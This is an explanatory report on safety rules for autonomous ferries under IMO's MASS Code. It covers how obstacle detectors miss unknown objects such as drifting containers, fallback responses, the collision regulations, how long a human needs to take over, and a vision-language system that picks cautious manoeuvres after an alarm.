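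If no alert comes, the remaining safeguard is a person. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a draft of the Code that human oversight seems to contradict the Code's definition of autonomy, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. A more immediate difficulty is that an operator supervising three ferries has no particular reason, without an alert, to look at the one with a container ahead.

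### A container inside the design domain

Most of the limits the Code suggests are on things that can be measured with instruments or read from charts. Its examples for an ODD are geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height. For the OE, it adds visibility, water depth, currents, day or night, and the number of ships nearby.

A detector's ability depends on its training data as well as these conditions. Two detectors could have the same written limits for light, wind and waves even if one was trained on seven classes of object from a single fjord and the other on hundreds from around the world. No instrument on the ferry measures how well the training images cover whatever is floating ahead.

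As a result, the detector can fail inside the written ODD and work outside it. In this table, the detector finds the buoy but misses the container, and the ODD covers only daylight.

| Scene | Within the written ODD? | Does the detector find the object? | Result under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy at noon | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
| Buoy at dusk | No | Yes | Degraded state, with an alert |
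| Container at noon | Yes | No | Normal operation, with no alert |
| Container at dusk | No | No | Degraded state, with an alert about the light |

The third row describes the most dangerous case because every measured condition is within its limits. The ferry can follow the whole chain correctly and still hit the container. At dusk, the ferry gets an alert for a different reason, and the operator might happen to see the container while checking the cameras.

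The alert in the second row may be unnecessary, since dusk didn't lower the segmentation networks' scores on LaRS. A developer should therefore set the light limit by testing the detector rather than assuming that it performs worse in lower light.

### Ways to include unknown objects

A developer could state the limit clearly by listing the known classes in the ODD. The Code allows this, because the design documents should include the "conditions and limitations" under which a system operates safely. But the system should also be able to detect when it has left its ODD. Here that means detecting an object outside the list, such as the container, and the list doesn't help the ferry do that.

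A better option is to keep the ODD measurable and add a claim about performance within it. For example, the developer could claim that in daylight, with waves below half a metre, the system detects any floating object at least 2 metres long and half a metre high from 150 metres away. Testers could check the claim with many different objects not in the training data, much as the man-overboard standard uses a test dummy.

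Developers can also treat unknown objects as a hazard in the risk assessment. The assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and protection should come mainly from independent layers. A novelty score that uses the detector's own features is not very independent of the detector, because features that make a container look like water could mislead both. Lidar would be more independent, although a container floating very low in the water might be hard for it to detect too.

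A drifting container should count as foreseeable. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that SOLAS has required reports of lost or drifting containers since 1 January 2026. A ferry operator could use these reports to mark an area as temporarily outside the cameras' ODD, and the ferry could then use its position to check whether it is inside that area. This works only for reported containers, which can still drift out of the marked area, and tree trunks would need another solution.

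### What an alarm about a new object means

If the ferry's monitor does flag the container at noon, the developer has to decide whether the novelty alarm means that the camera system has left its ODD, because the Code doesn't specify this.

If the alarm gives a position, the software can treat the container as an ordinary obstacle and pass its position to the collision-avoidance system. The ferry can stay in normal operation, because it was designed to avoid objects. It makes more sense to treat an alarm about the whole scene as a departure from the ODD.

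Although simpler, treating every novelty alarm as a departure from the ODD would put the ferry into a degraded state whenever a wake triggered a false alarm. The extra alerts would conflict with the Code's aim of minimising their number, and operators might start to ignore them. Waiting for a person to confirm each alarm before responding would prevent this, but it could use up the time needed to avoid a real container.

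### Fallback states and minimum risk conditions

Classification societies, which inspect ships and set technical rules for them, use a similar concept called a minimum risk condition (MRC). The MRC is a state of lowest practicable risk that a ship enters when it cannot continue normal operation.

A study published by EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, used the term for three ship concepts, including a passenger ship on a short domestic route. For selected automated functions, it described when the ship would move from a normal state to an abnormal one, or further into a "safe(r) state", the MRC. Experts then used these boundaries to identify hazards in a two-day workshop.

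The abnormal state roughly corresponds to the Code's degraded state, and the minimum risk condition (MRC) to its fallback state. But the names imply different standards. An MRC should be the safest practicable choice, while a fallback state should avoid intolerable risk and keep the situation from getting worse. Suppose the ferry could either hold its position in open water or move to a sheltered bay, and both risks are tolerable but the bay is safer. Either could serve as a fallback state under the Code, but only the bay would be the MRC.

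The trigger can differ too. The Code links the fallback state to the whole ship's OE, so losing one camera does not necessarily trigger it. A developer using both sets of terms should record which MRC corresponds to which fallback state and what triggers each. Otherwise, the operator and the software might respond differently to the same alarm.

Class rules are becoming more specific. DNV's 2021 guideline *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (DNV-CG-0264) sets out principles for assessing these ships and a process for approving new technology. DNV has since added class notations, which are labels showing that a ship meets additional rules. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the notations took effect in January 2025 and are intended to make these ships at least as safe as conventional ones. Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV write that the society developed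 them because earlier projects relied on broad guidelines and case-by-case assessments, which led to inconsistent interpretations of what was safe enough.

### What the Code leaves open

The same inconsistency could arise under the MASS Code, which IMO designed to set goals without prescribing technology. The Code contains no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for a monitor, no test for novelty, and no mention of machine learning or training data. A navigation system should continuously monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation", but the Code gives no figures for the size of object it should find or at what distance.

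Any such figures have to come from the approval process. The developer and the flag state, the country that registers the ship, should agree on how to evaluate the ship. By the end of the preliminary design stage, the documents should be detailed enough to set testable performance criteria. The general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Applying it to the container would require measuring how often a human lookout misses one. The whale trial on the Polarstern showed that people can miss a lot too.

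A flag state that wants evidence about unknown obstacles could still use several provisions in the Code:

- **Unexpected inputs.** The test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs". IMO may have had faulty sensor messages in mind, but an image of an unfamiliar object is also an unexpected input.
- **Full-scale tests.** Simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. A developer therefore couldn't rely only on edited images of containers.
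- **Data sources.** The data sources behind the software should be open to audit, so the flag state could ask which objects and conditions the training images show.
- **Records.** The ship should keep logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. If these include video, reviewers can look for objects that the monitor missed.
- **Provisional certificates.** A ship can start operating in a limited area while tests continue, with extra safeguards. The developer could use this period to measure false alarms in ordinary service.

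The Code also doesn't specify whether retraining a detector counts as a major modification, which would call for another survey. The developer should re-evaluate the description of how the ship operates whenever the software changes. But retraining could make the detector better at finding containers and worse at finding kayaks while the written limits for light, wind and waves stay the same. Flag states should probably ask for the novelty tests to be repeated after each retraining.

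A single worldwide error rate would be hard to justify because a ferry at 8 knots and a large cargo ship at 20 knots need to find obstacles at very different distances, and a miss has different consequences for each. But the rules could require every developer to state a miss rate, a false-alarm rate and the distance at the first alarm, and to explain how it measured them. Without this requirement, two flag states could approve the same camera system on very different evidence.

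### The timetable for a mandatory code

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the planned steps:

- **December 2026:** the safety committee re-establishes a working group to plan an experience-building phase for the current Code.
- **2028:** work on the mandatory code begins, using results from that phase and reviews by IMO's subcommittees.
- **By 1 July 2030:** IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code.
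- **1 January 2032:** the mandatory code takes effect.

DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date and says the committee may have to revisit the timetable. IMO can also adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase ends, so some of the evidence could come too late to influence the code.

IMO plans to agree on a template for the data to be collected in this phase. The template should cover missed obstacles and hours of operation as well as accidents and alarms.

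## Choosing a safe action after an alarm

The MASS Code calls for a predefined fallback state but doesn't specify what the ship should do in it. The ferry's software may have to act within seconds, often before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. The ferry can widen its safety margins, slow down, hold position, steer clear, anchor or hand control to a person. Each of these actions can lower the risk in one situation and raise it in another.

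### When each response helps

| Response | Lowers risk when | Raises risk when |
|---|---|---|
| Widen safety margins | The software knows where the object is but not what it is or how big | The channel is narrow, so the planner moves towards the shore or finds no route |
| Slow down | Something may be ahead and nobody is sure yet | The ferry steers with a rudder, which works poorly at low speed, or other ships are close behind |
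| Hold position | The surrounding water is clear and the thrusters can resist wind and current | The ferry is in a fairway, or the object is drifting towards it |
| Steer clear | The object's position is known and one side is clearly free | The whole image is unreliable, so the "free" side may hide something else |
| Anchor | The engines have failed and the ferry would drift ashore | The ferry is in a channel or may soon have to move again |
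| Hand over to a person | The person has enough time and a better view than the software | The person has too little time or only the same dark images |

Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping isn't always possible and can increase the danger. Suppose the ferry stops in a fairway, a marked channel for larger ships, while a cargo ship is approaching at 12 knots from a kilometre away. The cargo ship will arrive in about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. If it is large and the channel is narrow, it may have no room to turn and too little time to stop. The ferry would probably be safer moving slowly to the edge of the fairway before stopping, provided the water there is clear.

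In a strong current, the result of stopping depends on whether the ferry stops relative to the seabed or to the water. If the current runs at 2 knots and the ferry uses its thrusters to stay above one point on the seabed, a container drifting with the water from 75 metres upstream reaches it in little more than a minute. If the ferry stops relative to the water, both drift together and the gap stays about the same, apart from the effect of wind. But the ferry then drifts about 60 metres a minute towards whatever lies downstream.

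Slowing down in a current can also move a hazard out of the camera's view. To cross a 3-knot current in a straight line, the ferry has to point about 22 degrees upstream at 8 knots and about 49 degrees upstream at 4 knots. At the slower speed, a moored buoy on its route lies 49 degrees to the side of the bow, outside the view of a forward camera that covers 30 degrees on each side.

Steering clear creates a different problem if another ship is nearby, because its crew may not know why the ferry is turning. The Nautical Institute's *Why do ships ‘zig’ when they should have ‘zagged’?* describes exercises in which officers scored full marks on questions about the relevant collision rules. Even so, in 22 exercises officers took actions that cancelled out an attempt to avoid collision.

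### What the collision regulations require

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to the ferry whether a person or software is steering. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. If a monitor detects that the cameras are unreliable, part of the ferry's lookout has failed, and radar can replace that part only for objects that radar can pick up.

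Rule 6 requires a vessel to travel at a safe speed, at which it can avoid a collision and stop within a suitable distance. The factors to consider in choosing that speed include visibility, traffic, current and the possibility that radar won't detect small floating objects early enough. Rule 8 requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation, which supports slowing down while an alarm is unconfirmed.

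Rule 19 covers ships that can't see one another in or near fog, heavy rain, snow or similar conditions. They must adapt their speed to the visibility and keep their engines ready for an immediate manoeuvre. If a ship hears a fog signal ahead and hasn't ruled out a collision, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course, and stop if necessary. If it has detected another ship ahead by radar alone, it should avoid turning to port (left) unless it is overtaking that ship. A ferry steering round a container in fog may therefore have to consider a distant ship when choosing which side to pass on.

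Neither darkness alone nor a dirty lens counts as restricted visibility. On a clear evening, other crews can see the ferry and will expect it to follow the ordinary rules, even if its cameras are no longer useful. The ferry might have to give way to a boat that its cameras can't detect.

The COLREGs' rules on giving way don't cover a container, because it isn't a vessel, and they leave gaps even between ships. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) note in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that the COLREGs generally deal with two ships at a time and rely partly on "good seamanship". They conclude that software is very unlikely to handle every situation and will sometimes need a person.

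### How long a person needs

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of road-vehicle studies, defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. An operator can move a joystick before understanding what is ahead, so a short takeover time doesn't guarantee a good decision.

The figure of more than 20 seconds for inland vessels comes from experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024). Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that such figures apply only when the person is already in the control room.

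Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulator. Each participant dealt with two critical events. The automation detected the first and handed over control, but the participant had to notice the second. The researchers varied five conditions:

- the participant's background, as a gamer or a navigator
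- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand
- one vessel or three
- 20 or 60 seconds to act
- a decision support system or none

Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time or lacked decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, and longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. These results suggest that if the ferry's alarm sounds 20 seconds before a collision, handing control to an operator is a poor choice, especially if the operator is also supervising two other vessels.

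Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. This resembles an alert from an autonomous ship, because the master has to take over without having followed events. In an emergency, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and the longest answer was 10 minutes. In their most stressful calls, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available. The masters gave these times from memory. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator wouldn't have to make, although a remote operator may be busy with another ferry.

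The handover can itself cause errors. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) finds that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and a ferry alarm would often involve both.

The operator doesn't always have to steer by joystick. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes several ways of working, from passive monitoring through general instructions to direct control. An operator who only confirms "pass the object on the left" may need less time than one who has to steer, although the studies above don't measure this.

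### A time budget from 300 metres

At 8 knots, or 4.1 metres a second, the ferry would take 73 seconds to reach an object that the monitor first flags at 300 metres. The table subtracts the time for each step. It uses the earlier example of a monitor that processes one image a second, flags half the images of the container and waits for three flagged images in a row. It also assumes that the ferry slows by 0.1 metres per second every second, a figure that developers would have to replace with one from trials.

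| Step | Time taken | Distance travelled | Left to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flagged image | – | – | 300 m (73 s at full speed) |
| Confirming the alarm | 14 s | 58 m | 242 m (59 s) |
| Operator takes over | 20 s | 82 m | 160 m (39 s) |
| Stopping | 41 s | 85 m | 75 m |

The ferry takes 41 seconds to stop when the object is only 39 seconds away, yet it stops in time. While braking steadily, it covers half the distance that it would cover at full speed. The distance it needs is

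d = v (t_c + t_h) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t_c the time to confirm the alarm, t_h the takeover time and a the rate of slowing. With these figures, the longest takeover that still avoids a collision is about 38 seconds. A 60-second takeover is too long, and in three minutes the ferry would travel 740 metres.

The ferry can gain time by slowing to 4 knots at the first flagged image, without waiting for confirmation or for the operator. It then reaches the object after about 135 seconds instead of 73. Even if the operator needs 60 seconds to take over, the ferry could stop about 105 metres short of the object.

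If the monitor first flags the container at 80 metres, there is no time for a handover. An immediate automatic stop would need 85 metres, so the ferry would still hit the container at about 2 knots. Steering around it might work better. With an assumed turning radius of 50 metres, the ferry moves 10 metres sideways in the first 30 metres of the turn, though its stern swings outwards and the steering takes time to respond. The ferry can steer around the container only if the software has identified which side is clear.

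The same formula gives a maximum safe speed. If the monitor can't detect low containers until they are 80 metres away, an operator can stop the ferry in time only at speeds up to 3.6 knots. If the software stops the ferry once it has confirmed the alarm, the limit is about 5.5 knots. The COLREGs don't include this formula, but a developer could use it to justify a speed limit at dusk.

### Semantic Lookout

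In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues presented Semantic Lookout, a system that chooses a cautious manoeuvre for the time between an alarm and a takeover. It uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, because some hazards depend on meaning. A diver's flag, for example, shows that there may be people underwater. After an alarm, the system works as follows:

1. The eWaSR segmentation network labels the water in one camera image.
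2. Software generates short, straight paths from the bow and removes any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of something else.
3. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and draws them on the image with numbers. Number 0 means holding position.
4. The model receives this image and instructions to prefer 0 when uncertain. It returns short descriptions of the hazard, the danger and a suitable action, along with one number and its confidence.
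5. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot or holds its position until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

The vessel also holds its position if the model's output doesn't arrive in time or has the wrong format, or if no path is left after step 2. The model chooses only once, and the short manoeuvre leaves the voyage plan unchanged.

Step 2 keeps the vision-language model from choosing a path through a pier, but it relies on the segmentation network, eWaSR. If eWaSR labels a low container as water, a path through the container stays on the list, and the vision-language model has to detect the container itself. A fixed 40-pixel margin also covers less distance close to the boat, where there is the least time to correct a mistake.

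The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. If τ_m is the software's command and τ_h the operator's, the thrusters receive

τ_d = (1 − α) τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α) τ_h

At first α is 0, so the joystick works at half strength. While the operator keeps using the joystick, α rises steadily to 1, at which point the software's command no longer has any effect. This makes the transition smooth and lets the vessel return to automatic control if the connection fails partway through. However, if the operator's and the software's commands are equally strong but in opposite directions, the vessel follows the software's command for the first third of the transition. An operator who grabs the joystick to avoid a swimmer would probably want full control at once.

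### Forty harbour scenes

The researchers tested the choices on 40 scenes filmed from a 5-metre research boat in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. The scenes were split equally between a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The fire and sign scenes were real images edited with AI. At least 11 people rated each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. The best model setting was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and a majority vote over three answers. The table compares it with two fixed rules.

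| Choice | Fire (of 10) | Diver's flag (of 10) | Person in water (of 10) | Sign (of 10) | Acceptable overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 68% (52–80%) |
| Always hold position | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 45% (31–60%) |
| Always keep to starboard | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 50% (35–65%) |

Semantic Lookout did best overall, but the intervals overlap. The 68% is probably a little high, since the researchers chose the best of 21 model settings using these same scenes. Semantic Lookout's choice was among the raters' favourites in 48% of scenes, compared with 38% for holding position and 13% for keeping to starboard.

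The simple rule of keeping to starboard did slightly better than the model in scenes with diver's flags and scenes with people in the water, the two kinds with real hazards. There were only ten scenes of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support using the model instead of the rule when people are in the water. The system holds position whenever the model fails to answer, but raters accepted that action in only one of the ten diver's-flag scenes.

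Small hazards caused most of the errors. The researchers had another model score each description of a scene, and looked at the lowest-scoring quarter. This group included about 64% of the descriptions of scenes with diver's flags, 30% of those with people in the water, 12% of those with signs and 1% of those with fires. Models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy or clutter. Some recommended slowing down without identifying the hazard, which could mislead an operator into thinking the system had understood the scene.

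Good scene understanding also didn't guarantee a good choice of action. GPT-4.1 was among the best at describing hazards, but its results in all four categories match those of always holding position, so it apparently held position even for many hazards it described correctly. Changing the instructions to encourage movement didn't help, and it reduced GPT-5's acceptable choices from 68% to 59%.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise small flags and swimmers much better. They would still have to choose from straight paths in a single forward view, without checking again as the situation changes.

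On the fire scenes, the researchers simulated each choice for 60 seconds and measured the change in distance from the fire. Semantic Lookout moved the boat 3.5 metres further away on average. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer, and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer. Semantic Lookout's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away, and one scene accounts for more than half of the total gain. After 10 seconds, the boat was on average slightly closer to the fire than if it had held its position.

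These simulations started with the boat at rest, but the ferry would be moving at 8 knots when the alarm came. It would travel about 66 metres in the 16 seconds that the best setting needed to produce an answer. A faster setting, which took about 7 seconds, produced acceptable choices in 60% of scenes. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that responds in under 10 seconds and repeats its assessment, and a slower model for cases that allow more time. The ferry should also start slowing before the first answer arrives.

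### Five runs on the water

The researchers then ran the whole sequence five times on the real boat. They placed a diver's flag on a blue buoy and raised each alarm by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, it identified the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. All five participants took over from the remote operations centre and steered safely to the nearest dock, though three had never driven a boat.

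The runs show that the parts work together on a real vessel, but they provide little evidence of how well people take over under pressure. Participants imagined they were in charge of ten ferries but dealt with only one boat. Colleagues brought them to the control station after the software had begun its manoeuvre, so nobody had to notice an alarm while doing something else.

Even so, several participants were unsure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They often missed details on the map while watching the camera view, and found the model's text too long to read during the manoeuvre. They asked to see the hazard and the boat's expected path in the camera view. The researchers also recommend that the screen always show who is in control.

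### Matching the response to the uncertainty

A system can also respond in stages. Jungbauer's 2026 TKMS proposal would widen safety margins as uncertainty rises, and he suggests that the route planner could trigger a minimum risk condition. The summary of his talk gives no thresholds or formula for either response.

A simple version for the ferry could use the mutual information (MI) between several networks, in bits:

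margin = 20 m × (1 + 2 MI)

In the earlier example, all five networks confidently called the container a vessel (MI 0.003 bits) but disagreed about a distant boat (MI 0.09 bits). The ferry would keep 20.1 metres from the container and 23.6 metres from the boat. The container gets the smaller margin even though it is the unknown obstacle, and an object that the detector misses gets no margin. Low uncertainty therefore shouldn't be a reason to reduce caution, although high uncertainty can be a reason to add it.

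Jungbauer also proposes using explainable AI during development to find out why a detector fails, for example whether it recognises ships by their hulls or by the texture of the water. Developers could then list these weaknesses in the safety analysis instead of a general "AI error". Knowing the weaknesses might also help them choose responses. If a detector depends on water texture, they could have the ferry slow down whenever the surface looks unusual.

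Staged responses could combine several kinds of evidence. For the ferry, they might look like this:

| What the software has found | Response |
|---|---|
| A possible object, not yet confirmed | Slow down and keep the planned course |
| A confirmed object with a clear side | Steer clear with a wide margin and inform the operator |
| A confirmed object with no clear side | Stop relative to the water and call the operator |
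| An unreliable view of the whole scene | Slow to a speed that suits the remaining sensors and call the operator |
| No answer from the operator | Leave the fairway if the route is clear, then hold position |

Slowing down comes first because it is easy to reverse and helps with both a new object and bad visibility. The later steps depend on the location. In a strong current, for example, the third response needs enough open water downstream.

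A fixed table can't cover every combination of current, traffic and thruster faults. *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels* proposes a decision model that chooses actions when the situation is only partly known. It accounts for unsafe actions by the vessel's control system as well as its route planning. Such a model could compare stopping with drifting, but it would need realistic probabilities for both.

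### What false alarms cost

The time lost to a false alarm depends on the response. If the ferry slows to 4 knots and then speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 10 seconds. If it stops, waits a minute for the operator and speeds up again, it loses about 101 seconds. The next table shows the effect of six false alarms an hour, the rate of the shipboard whale detector. It assumes that one real novelty appears per 100 hours and that the monitor catches 90% of them.

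| Response to every alarm | Delay per hour | Delay for each real object caught |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 4 knots | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Stop and wait a minute | 10 minutes | 19 hours |

A two-hour delay might be acceptable if it avoids a collision with a container, but a ferry that loses ten minutes of every hour can't keep a timetable. Each needless stop in a fairway also puts the ship at risk from other ships. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence for stopping than for slowing down.

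Even slowing down is practical only if the monitor raises fairly few alarms. If the ferry slowed at the first flagged image, the embedding monitor could trigger as many as 144 slowdowns an hour, or one every 25 seconds. A slowdown that the software cancels after five seconds delays the ferry by less than a second, but passengers would notice so many of them, and so would nearby crews trying to predict the ferry's movements.

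Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore real ones. If a monitor catches 90% of new objects but the operator dismisses half of all alarms without looking, the operator checks alarms for only 45% of those objects. Veitch and colleagues' experiment can't show how quickly operators start ignoring alarms, because each participant dealt with only two events.

The masters' survey gives some indirect evidence that alerts can be unhelpful even in real emergencies. In their most stressful calls, 11 of 37 masters found the bridge's automatic messages and alarms ineffective, while only one found the officer's handover ineffective. Wróbel and colleagues note that an operator taking over an autonomous ship would at first have only the automatic information. An alert that shows the container in the camera image, its distance and what the ferry is already doing would let the operator check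 it in a few seconds.

Murray and colleagues recommend handing over to a remote operator when a model is very uncertain, but also keeping calls to the remote centre to a minimum. The ferry could do both by slowing down on its own at the first sign of an object and calling the operator only if the object persists. Under the 14-second confirmation rule, a ferry that slows as soon as it flags an object 300 metres away is still about 250 metres from it when the operator gets the call.
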